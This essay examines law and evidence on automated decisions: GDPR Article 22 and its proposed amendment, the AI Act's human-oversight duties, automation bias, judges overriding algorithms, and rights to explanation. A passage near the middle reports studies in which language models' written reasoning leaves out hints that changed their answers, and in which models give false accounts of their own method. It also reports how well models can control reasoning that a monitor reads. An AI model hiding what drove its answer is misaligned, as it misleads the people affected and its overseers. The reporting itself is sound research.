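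The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to pass off a machine's decision as a bank clerk's, but the court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the prohibition to apply. A bank that refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score. A bank that refuses 60 per cent is a harder case, particularly if it would have refused half of them anyway. Oddly, a more accurate score is more likely to fall under the prohibition, because a sensible lender relies more heavily on a score that predicts well.

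### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article in its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. Under it, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". An accompanying recital, which explains the law but is not one of its rules, adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated systems should use the less intrusive one.

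EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Both forms logically rule out the same decisions, but the difference could matter in a doubtful case, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The change to the contract exception is more important. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company cannot call automation "necessary" if an effective, less intrusive method exists. An online lender that could afford to hire clerks is therefore in a weak position today, and the Commission's wording would have removed that obstacle. EDRi feared that automated decisions would become the default in employment and credit. But the proposal replaced only the first two paragraphs, so the right to human intervention afterwards would have survived.

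Neither the present article nor the proposed one makes permission to use a machine depend on its accuracy. The present article can stop a lender from using a machine that makes fewer errors than its clerks, and the proposed one would let the lender use a machine even if it made more errors than they do.

In February 2026, the member states' governments dropped the amendment to Article 22 from their first compromise draft in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) confirms that the draft omits both the amendment and its recital, leaving the article unchanged.

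The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. By then the main disputes were about other issues. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes arguments over cookie banners and the use of personal data to train AI, and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text. The governments had revised the package several times since February, so the deletion that month does not prove what the October text provides on Article 22.

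The European Parliament must also adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council and anything can become law (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, which the campaign group noyb counted and graded in its *Ranking* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. That date may slip because a split inside the largest political group, the European People's Party, paused Parliament's talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.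 The original Article 22 still applies.

### Britain, the AI Act and Wisconsin

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now let a computer make significant decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they ask. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

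Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This puts the guidelines' test into the statute, but it defines one vague phrase by another. The Act's only further guidance is to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers may make regulations about which kinds of involvement count, so they could decide without a new Act whether the official with 72 seconds per file is meaningfully involved.

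Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that score credit applicants or help judges apply the law. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

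These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval in June, and the change has been in force since July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit, benefits and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Unlike Article 22, Article 14 applies even if a person makes every decision, and it does not give anyone a right to have a person decide.

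American courts have addressed the matter under due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, and gave him six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not check how the program worked because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.

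The court upheld the sentence. Judges may consult such a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the determining factor. Reports that contain a score must also carry written warnings, including that the program's method is secret and that some studies have found it more likely to rate minority offenders as high-risk. The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

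That assurance is hard to verify, and the rule itself is close to contradictory. A score is useful to a judge only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and whenever it does, it has made the difference between a shorter and a longer term, which the court said it must not do. The court responded by treating the score as one of several factors, but that does not help an offender whose term would have been shorter without it.

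### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Legislators often require human oversight without checking whether people can provide it. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. The policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly oversees it.

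Automation bias is one reason for this failure. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but occasionally missed an event shown on the gauges. These students responded to only 59 per cent of the events the aid missed, whereas students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the other instruments plainly contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

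Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of two decades of research found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. In a small trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the suggestions. These doctors scored 73 per cent, while the others scored 85 per cent. A duty to be aware of automation bias, like the one in Article 14, may therefore achieve little by itself.

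Working conditions can have the same effect. Polish job centres once used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks were free to change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group. The foundation said this was because clerks had little time and some feared trouble with their superiors.

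People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that is right. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. Seeing the model make forecasts made people less willing to bet on it, even when they saw it outperform them. This was because they also saw it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than their own.

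Managers who overrule a machine's advice can make decisions worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers who more often chose lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had mostly been acting on good private information about the candidates, their choices should have turned out better than the test's.

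### Judges who override, and people who work with AI

The closest study of overrides in court is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. In the American city they studied, bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may depart from it. Pretrial misconduct can be observed only for defendants who are released (the selective labels problem), so Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. They then compared the misconduct that followed each judge's decisions with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had chosen the same number of defendants to release.

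Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness between racial groups. These better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic features of a case. Human discretion therefore has some value, but a rule that gives it to every judge makes decisions worse on balance. A court could in principle keep records of each judge's overrides and let only the successful judges override. It would need many cases for each judge, because some will have good records by luck.

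Overrides can also bring back discriminatory bias. Alex Albright found this in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without a money bond the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

Some overrides reflect a disagreement about aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores at sentencing. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending overall, partly because judges were lenient with young offenders whom the program rated as risky. Young people do reoffend more, but many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy. The judges' leniency was an error if reoffending is all that matters, but it might have been correct if sentences should also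 reflect blame.

Outside the courts, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The first comparison supports giving people an AI tool, but the second is the relevant one for choosing between a machine alone and a machine with a human reviewer.

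The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI, working with it improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task can apparently tell when to trust the machine. If so, human review helps least when machines outperform people, which is also when the argument for delegating to them because they decide better is strongest.

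Most of those experiments took place in laboratories or online, used systems from before mid-2023, and did not involve a defendant's liberty. Field experiments have had more mixed results. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk score and recommendation in a randomly selected portion of 1,891 cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, but decisions made by the algorithm alone would generally have been worse than the judge's. Kleinberg and colleagues found the reverse in New York. One likely reason is that the Wisconsin tool is a simple points system with nine factors, while the New York program learned from hundreds of thousands of cases. A court that uses a weak tool may well need its judges to override it.

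The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which teams of social workers in an American county decided which reports of child abuse to investigate. Some teams could see an algorithm's risk score. Among the more than 4,000 children in the trial, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by around 30 per cent. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it let them spend more of their discussion on details of the report that the algorithm did not use.

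Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision using the interview and a test. After AI interviews, they made 12 per cent more job offers, and 17 per cent more of the applicants were still employed after a month. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which people gather the evidence and a machine assesses it. The trial had no group in which the AI also made the decisions, so it doesn't show whether the recruiters decided better than the AI would have.

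### The reviewer's dilemma

Human review adds cost and delay but very little else if the reviewer almost never overrules the machine. Reviewers who often overrule it bring back the noise it was supposed to remove, because the outcome then depends on who reviews the case.

The steady machine and the five judges from the earlier sentencing example show the trade-off. The correct sentence is 5 years, the machine always gives 6.5, and the judges average 6 with a noise squared of 3.6. Suppose each judge now starts from the machine's sentence and moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the sentence she would have given by herself. The average sentence is then 6.5 − 0.5*w*, and the judges' differences shrink in proportion to *w*, so:

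mean squared error = (1.5 − 0.5*w*)² + 3.6*w*²

At *w* = 0 the judges accept the machine's decisions unchanged, and the error is 2.25. The error falls to a minimum of about 2.10 when they move roughly a fifth of the way towards their own view, and rises above 2.25 once they move more than 39 per cent of the way. The best possible review therefore removes about 6 per cent of the error, and judges who give their own view and the machine's equal weight increase it. Review can reduce the error here only because the judges are less biased than the machine.

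The arithmetic is simpler for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that a machine gets 850 out of 1,000 benefit claims right, and that mistaken grants and refusals are equally bad.

| Reviewer | Departures from the machine | Departures that are right | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | – | 850 |
| Overrides at random | 200 | 30 | 710 |
| Always follows her own view, which is right 80% of the time | 290 | 120 | 800 |
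| Departs only on new evidence | 30 | 24 | 868 |

If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, she departs from its decision in 290 cases, wrongly in 170 and rightly in 120, so her overrides produce a net increase of 50 wrong decisions. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time may understandably trust her own judgment, but overriding improves the total only if more than half of the departures are right. Her overall accuracy therefore matters less than her accuracy in the cases where she and the machine disagree, and the machine is right more often in those cases if it is more accurate overall.

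Rules about "solely" automated decisions can push reviewers to override the machine even when it is right. Frequent overrides are the easiest evidence that human involvement is meaningful, and a very low rate looks like rubber-stamping. A benefits office with an excellent machine might therefore find it safer in court to have officials who regularly disagree with it, whether or not they are right. A better test would check whether reviewers have the time and information to notice mistakes and the authority to correct them, and whether they notice mistakes planted deliberately.

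Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to tell when the machine is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights such growths, the doctors found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so the patients may have differed. But if the effect is real, working with the machine can make people less effective as a safeguard against its errors.

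### When review does help

Review works best when the reviewer has relevant information that the machine lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child welfare program to show wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The workers had spoken to the people reporting the abuse and could see records that did not fit the score. The official with 400 refusals could not have done the same, because she sees only the machine's draft.

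Extra information does not guarantee a better decision, since the reviewer still has to combine it with the machine's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists X-rays with or without an AI's assessment, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's assessment did not on average. Radiologists gave the assessment too little weight relative to their own opinion, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless doctors can correct these habits, hospitals should usually give a case to the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

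Dividing cases by risk has worked well in breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to a procedure in which an AI first rated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious spots marked by the AI. In results published in 2025, the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, with 44 per cent less reading work and almost no increase in false alarms. A follow-up in 2026 found that the AI group had no more cancers diagnosed between screenings than the ordinary group. A benefits office could similarly send officials the claims its program is least certain about, and give them more than 72 seconds for each.

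Reviewing only one kind of outcome can also make sense. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful grant, an official who overturns refusals does more good than harm by being right just over a third of the time. This supports one-sided rules like California's on refusals of care.

On these grounds, the right to human intervention in Article 22(3) is easier to defend than the rule that a person must take part from the start. A claimant who contests a refusal can explain that the income in the file belonged to someone with the same name, which neither the machine nor an official reading the same file could have known. People who are ill, or who do not read official letters, are less likely to complain, so an office that relied only on complaints would leave many errors in their cases uncorrected. It could find some of these errors by phoning a random sample of the people it had refused.

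The reviewer's advantage can shrink as machines improve. A language model can read the claimant's letter as well as the official can, and an office can have it ask the claimant questions. To find out whether its officials still improve decisions, an office could have them decide a random sample of cases before they see the machine's answer, then investigate the cases where the two disagree. If the officials are right in fewer than half of those, letting them override the machine causes more mistakes than it prevents. This harms claimants overall unless the mistakes it prevents are worse than the ones it causes.

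## The reasons a person is owed

A claimant who asks an official to reconsider a machine's refusal needs to know what to object to. Many critics of machine decisions start from this need. Their argument from explanation has four premises:

1. Anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes that person reasons.
2. Those reasons must be the ones that produced the decision.
3. Machines cannot supply such reasons.
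4. People can.

If the premises are true, human decision-makers have an advantage that does not depend on accuracy, but the argument does not establish how much that advantage is worth. If a program would wrongly refuse 50 claimants in a thousand and officials would wrongly refuse 100, anyone who prefers the officials has to think that true explanations justify 50 more wrongful refusals.

### Three things called explanation

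Suppose a program refuses a woman a housing benefit and she asks why. The office could describe how the program averages each applicant's income over the past year and refuses anyone whose average is above €1,500 a month. She can then see that a one-off redundancy payment pushed up her average, which helps her correct the mistake. The office could instead justify the outcome by arguing that people on that income can usually pay their own rent. This gives her grounds to accept the refusal, or to argue that the limit is too low. The office could also give a true account of what determined the decision in her case. If the program had also learned to mark down applicants from her district, she would need to know this to contest the refusal as discriminatory.

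A justification can be sound even though it played no part in the decision. The American judges in the war crimes experiment wrote opinions about the law, but their rulings varied with how sympathetic the defendant was. The argument requires what Cox (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, calls an "aligned explanation" in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, in which the reasons given are also the reasons that produced the decision. Cox says people need this match to plan ahead. If the office cited the woman's income but refused her because of her district, she could reduce her income and be refused again. She also could not be sure that the office had treated someone with the same income in the same way.

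### What decision-makers owe in ethics

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that decision-makers owe people reasons. She holds that people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and does not impose too great a burden. Reasons protect an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's life around them, and get mistakes corrected. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. One of her examples is a program that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify ineffective teachers. Teachers lost their jobs because of its scores and could find nobody to explain why.

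Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to know the rules in outline, the main reasons for them, and what someone in their position generally must do to get a better result. The institution should also provide experts free of charge, much as caseworkers in Indiana once told welfare claimants which signature was missing from a form. But people usually have no right to know what motivated the decision-maker. Vredenburgh's example is Australia's unlawful welfare debt scheme, which spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight. If a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the program would assign her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights and treat benefits she had properly claimed while out of work as overpayments. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without a detailed account of their own case.

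On this defence, then, people are owed reasons, but these mostly need not be the reasons that produced the decision. The defence applies equally to bureaucracies, which can be as hard to understand as any program. Vredenburgh would rule out some opaque systems altogether, mainly where they impose serious harms or withhold things people are entitled to, and nobody can learn how to comply with their rules. The same test would rule out an equally opaque office staffed by humans.

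Other philosophers dispute the right or justify it differently. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* starts from the public instead of the individual applicant, and argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. There could then be a duty to explain even if a particular claimant had no use for an explanation.

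### What the law requires

European law comes closer to requiring a true account. In the leading case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

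A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed to see her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that the GDPR entitles people in CK's position to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed list of every step is enough, because ordinary people could not use either. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.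 If the score she received differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency must explain the difference. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

An invented justification, however plausible, would not meet this standard. The explanation is meant to let people use their right under Article 22 to contest the decision. But this right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, so a clerk who refused CK on his own judgment would not owe her one under the same provision.

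### Can machines give their real reasons?

Some machines' decisions are easy to explain. Anyone can add up the points in the Wisconsin bail court's system. The New York bail program is harder to explain. An engineer can trace a defendant's path through every decision tree, but nobody could understand the result as a reason. Cox adopts a distinction by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas between systems that are inscrutable in this way and systems whose rules are clear but make no intuitive sense. For example, if a lender's program favours people who charge their phones at night, an applicant can know exactly why she was refused a loan and still see no justification.

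Engineers can also build a simpler program that imitates the complicated one and explain the simpler one instead. Vredenburgh thinks this is often good enough. Cox reports Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen's objection that the imitation must differ from the original, since an exact copy would be just as hard to understand. If the two programs agree on 95 of 100 applicants, the other five will get wrong reasons. Some of the 95 may too, because two programs can reach the same result in different ways.

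A language model can give its reasons in plain language, but those reasons may not be what determined its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so an applicant should not assume that a long explanation is honest.

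Those hints were artificial, but a similar fault appears without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger, older or further south than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. Some models answered yes both times and wrote a different argument for each answer. This happened in anywhere from 13 per cent of question pairs, for GPT-4o mini, to 0.04 per cent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The fault was already rare in the best models of 2025, even though one of them usually didn't mention the hints in the other experiment.

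A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

A model's written working is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was too hard to do without written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from someone reading those steps. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models had much less control over their working than over their final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions such as avoiding a certain word about 3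 per cent of the time in its working and about 62 per cent of the time in its final answer. The working is therefore better evidence of how a model decided than an opinion written afterwards, but a litigant would normally receive only the opinion. The working also becomes weaker evidence as models learn to solve harder problems without it, and newer models may be better at controlling it.

These findings are a good reason not to take a language model's opinion on trust, but they do not show that machines can never give their real reasons. An office could use a points system when a true account of the reasons matters most, though it might have to accept more errors.

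### Are human minds any clearer?

Huq denies that people's decisions are easier to understand than a machine's. Scientists have no accepted theory of how thought arises in the brain, and nobody can look directly into another person's mind. We attribute beliefs and motives to one another, and we are right often enough to get along. Courts have elaborate rules for testing testimony. To examine programs, engineers can keep tamper-evident records, choose a design that is easier to interpret, or change the inputs and watch the output. Huq adds that a criminal court may baffle an untrained defendant as much as any algorithm would.

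Psychologists have found that people also leave influences out of their explanations, much as the hints were left out. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

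Huq's comparison still leaves people with one advantage over programs, because their hidden reasons are easier to guess even when both are equally opaque. We understand other people partly because we resemble them, and a judge's likely prejudices are familiar. A lawyer knows to ask whether a judge disliked the defendant, but might never think to ask whether a program gave weight to the format of a date.

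### The conscientious judge

Cox's objection concerns judges who know their own reasons and whose reasons are good, so it doesn't rely on hidden prejudice or on how little we understand the brain. Such judges may face normative uncertainty, meaning they could know all the facts and still be unsure what they ought to do. Cox assumes only that judges can decide wrongly, that a conscientious judge tries to decide as she ought to, and that she responds rationally when she is unsure.

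In Cox's example, a driverless car is heading for a crowd at a junction. A bystander named Turner hacks into it and swerves it into a cyclist, Primo, who sues. The judge thinks two views of the law are equally likely to be right. Under the first, Turner has a complete defence because she acted to save the public. Under the second, that defence fails when someone has used another person's body as a mere means. The judge also thinks a mistake either way would be equally bad, so he may as well toss a coin. But he should not write that he did, because on both views the case has a clear answer and a ruling based on a coin is obviously wrong. He writes a conventional opinion for whichever side won the toss.

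Exact ties are rare, but Cox argues that the mismatch also arises when a judge leans one way. Suppose a tenant appeals against her eviction two days late because she was in hospital. The judge is 60 per cent confident in a strict reading of the statute, which forbids hearing the appeal, and 40 per cent confident in a generous reading, which requires hearing it. If the strict reading is right, hearing the appeal wastes a day of the court's time, which the judge counts as 1 unit of harm. If the generous reading is right and the judge refuses to hear the appeal, the tenant unjustly loses her home, which the judge counts as 5 units.

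| Ruling | Harm if the strict reading is right (60%) | Harm if the generous reading is right (40%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to hear the appeal | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Hear the appeal | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The judge hears the appeal, although she thinks the law probably forbids it, because she would refuse only if she were more than five-sixths sure of the strict reading. An opinion that gave this reasoning would be legally wrong under either reading. The strict one gives her no power to hear a late appeal, however little harm it does, and the generous one gives the tenant a right to a hearing that does not depend on her doubts. She therefore writes that the statute's purpose requires courts to hear people who were in hospital, which is a respectable justification but omits the calculation that decided the case.

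Suppose the next late appellant was also in hospital but stands to lose only a small deposit, so that a wrongful refusal would do 1 unit of harm. The expected harm of refusing falls to 0.4, below the 0.6 expected from hearing the appeal, and a judge who reasons in the same way will refuse. The reasons given in the tenant's case apply word for word to the second appellant, who would rely on them and wrongly expect the appeal to be heard. Critics fear that machines will fail to guide people in the same way.

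Cox argues that people most want reasons in hard cases, even if such cases are unusual, and that a similar gap is hidden in easy ones. When every theory the judge takes seriously gives the same result, her opinion does not show which theory she would follow if their results differed.

A better reply is that the law sometimes lets judges admit their doubts. Under the rule of lenity, American courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A judge who applies it can truthfully write that she ruled for the defendant because she was unsure. If the tenant's legal system had a similar rule for late appeals, the mismatch would disappear. Cox's argument is therefore strongest where the law has no open rule for cases of doubt, and legislatures could add more such rules.

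Cox also shows that a conscientious judge will not disclose her real reasons, but not that she cannot. If an inquiry questioned her, she could tell the truth. This doesn't help the tenant, because losing parties don't normally get to cross-examine the judge. But it could matter for officials, because some legal systems require them to account for their decisions under oath.

With these qualifications, Cox's objection succeeds against the claim that people reliably supply the reasons that produced their decisions. A clerk who refuses a permit because a document is missing can give a true account of the decision, but so can a program that applies the same checklist. In hard cases, we can't assume that a judge's opinion or a language model's gives a true account. Cox does not conclude in favour of machines, and uses the same uncertainty in the second half of the article to challenge the better-decision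 argument.

### Changing the facts of the case

If written reasons are unreliable, people could instead test the system that decided their case. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting anyone who loses out from a serious automated decision submit altered versions of their case to see whether the outcome changes. A borrower who learns that she scored 0.73 when she needed 0.80 knows why she was refused, but not whether the score was right. If removing a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name raises her score to 0.82, she has evidence that the error cost her the loan. If changing her age from 58 to 38 has the same effect, she has evidence of discrimination. The lender would not have to reveal how its program works.

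The Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case is similar, except that the company would choose which changes to report. A company is unlikely to reveal voluntarily that a younger applicant would have succeeded.

An American job applicant tested hiring software for age bias without any special right to do so. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject older applicants. That applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

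Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms to show how much evidence matters. Among those that had ended, plaintiffs won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, but only 1 of the 11 in which they had none. These figures are weak evidence of what a new right would achieve. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Plaintiffs who can do that probably have stronger cases anyway. Stewart accepts that the figures do not show that access causes success.

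Tests have an important advantage over reasons, because they don't require anyone to trust an explanation. Someone can test a language model by changing one fact and having it decide the case again, which works even if the model's explanation leaves out what influenced it. A losing party cannot test a human judge this way, because the judge would remember the original case.

Yet changing one fact at a time can mislead. Suppose a program refuses anyone who has either large debts or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. Neither removing the debts nor lengthening the history would change the result, so each factor would seem irrelevant when tested alone. She would have to change both at once. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and a borrower who tried them all would learn a good deal about the company's secret method. Stewart therefore suggests that licensed representatives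 do the testing in high-risk areas. If the program is a language model, they would also have to repeat each test, because its answers can vary by chance. The applicant could learn about both obstacles from a plain statement of the rule.

Testing a system also can't show whether a factor ought to count. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family who could do this. Even if an applicant could rerun the test and find the answer that turned the score red, she might not know what that answer was supposed to measure or whether it was relevant to the job. To argue about that, she would need the employer's justification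 for using the test.

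## Treatment as an individual, discretion and mercy

Even a full justification of the personality test might not have satisfied Kyle Behm. If the employer had shown that people who gave similar answers tended to do badly in the job, Behm could have replied that he was not those people. Others who feel that a machine has treated them as a number object to something different. Their complaints come down to three:

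- The machine judges me by what other people like me did.
- It misses what is unusual about my case.
- It cannot set the rule aside when the rule is too harsh.

A speed camera measures a driver's own speed, so she is not judged by other people's driving. But she may have been taking an injured child to hospital, which the camera could not record. She may also think the fine is too harsh if paying it means missing the rent, even though every fact on the notice is correct.

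### Judged by what other people did

When the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams in 2020, exam boards used an algorithm to set grades. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, describes it as perhaps the best-known algorithm in British public services. It used past results at each student's school and teachers' rankings of their students, so a gifted student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade was unlikely to get one. About 39 per cent of grades came out lower than teachers had proposed, and within days the government let students have the teachers' grades if those were higher. The share of A and A* grades then rose to about 38 per cent, from about 25 per cent the year before, so the teachers had almost certainly been generous. The algorithm stayed closer to earlier standards, but it judged students partly by other students' past results.

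Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this. Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* compares two leading accounts. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not. In one of the paper's examples, a head of admissions throws away Muhammad's college application because his name suggests that he belongs to a group with a higher crime rate. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the head of admissions goes wrong by ignoring better evidence about Muhammad, such as his CV. The exam boards made a similar mistake, because teachers had years of evidence about each student's work and the algorithm used little of it beyond the rankings. A program that read all of that work would meet Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, perhaps more easily than an official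 with 72 seconds per file.

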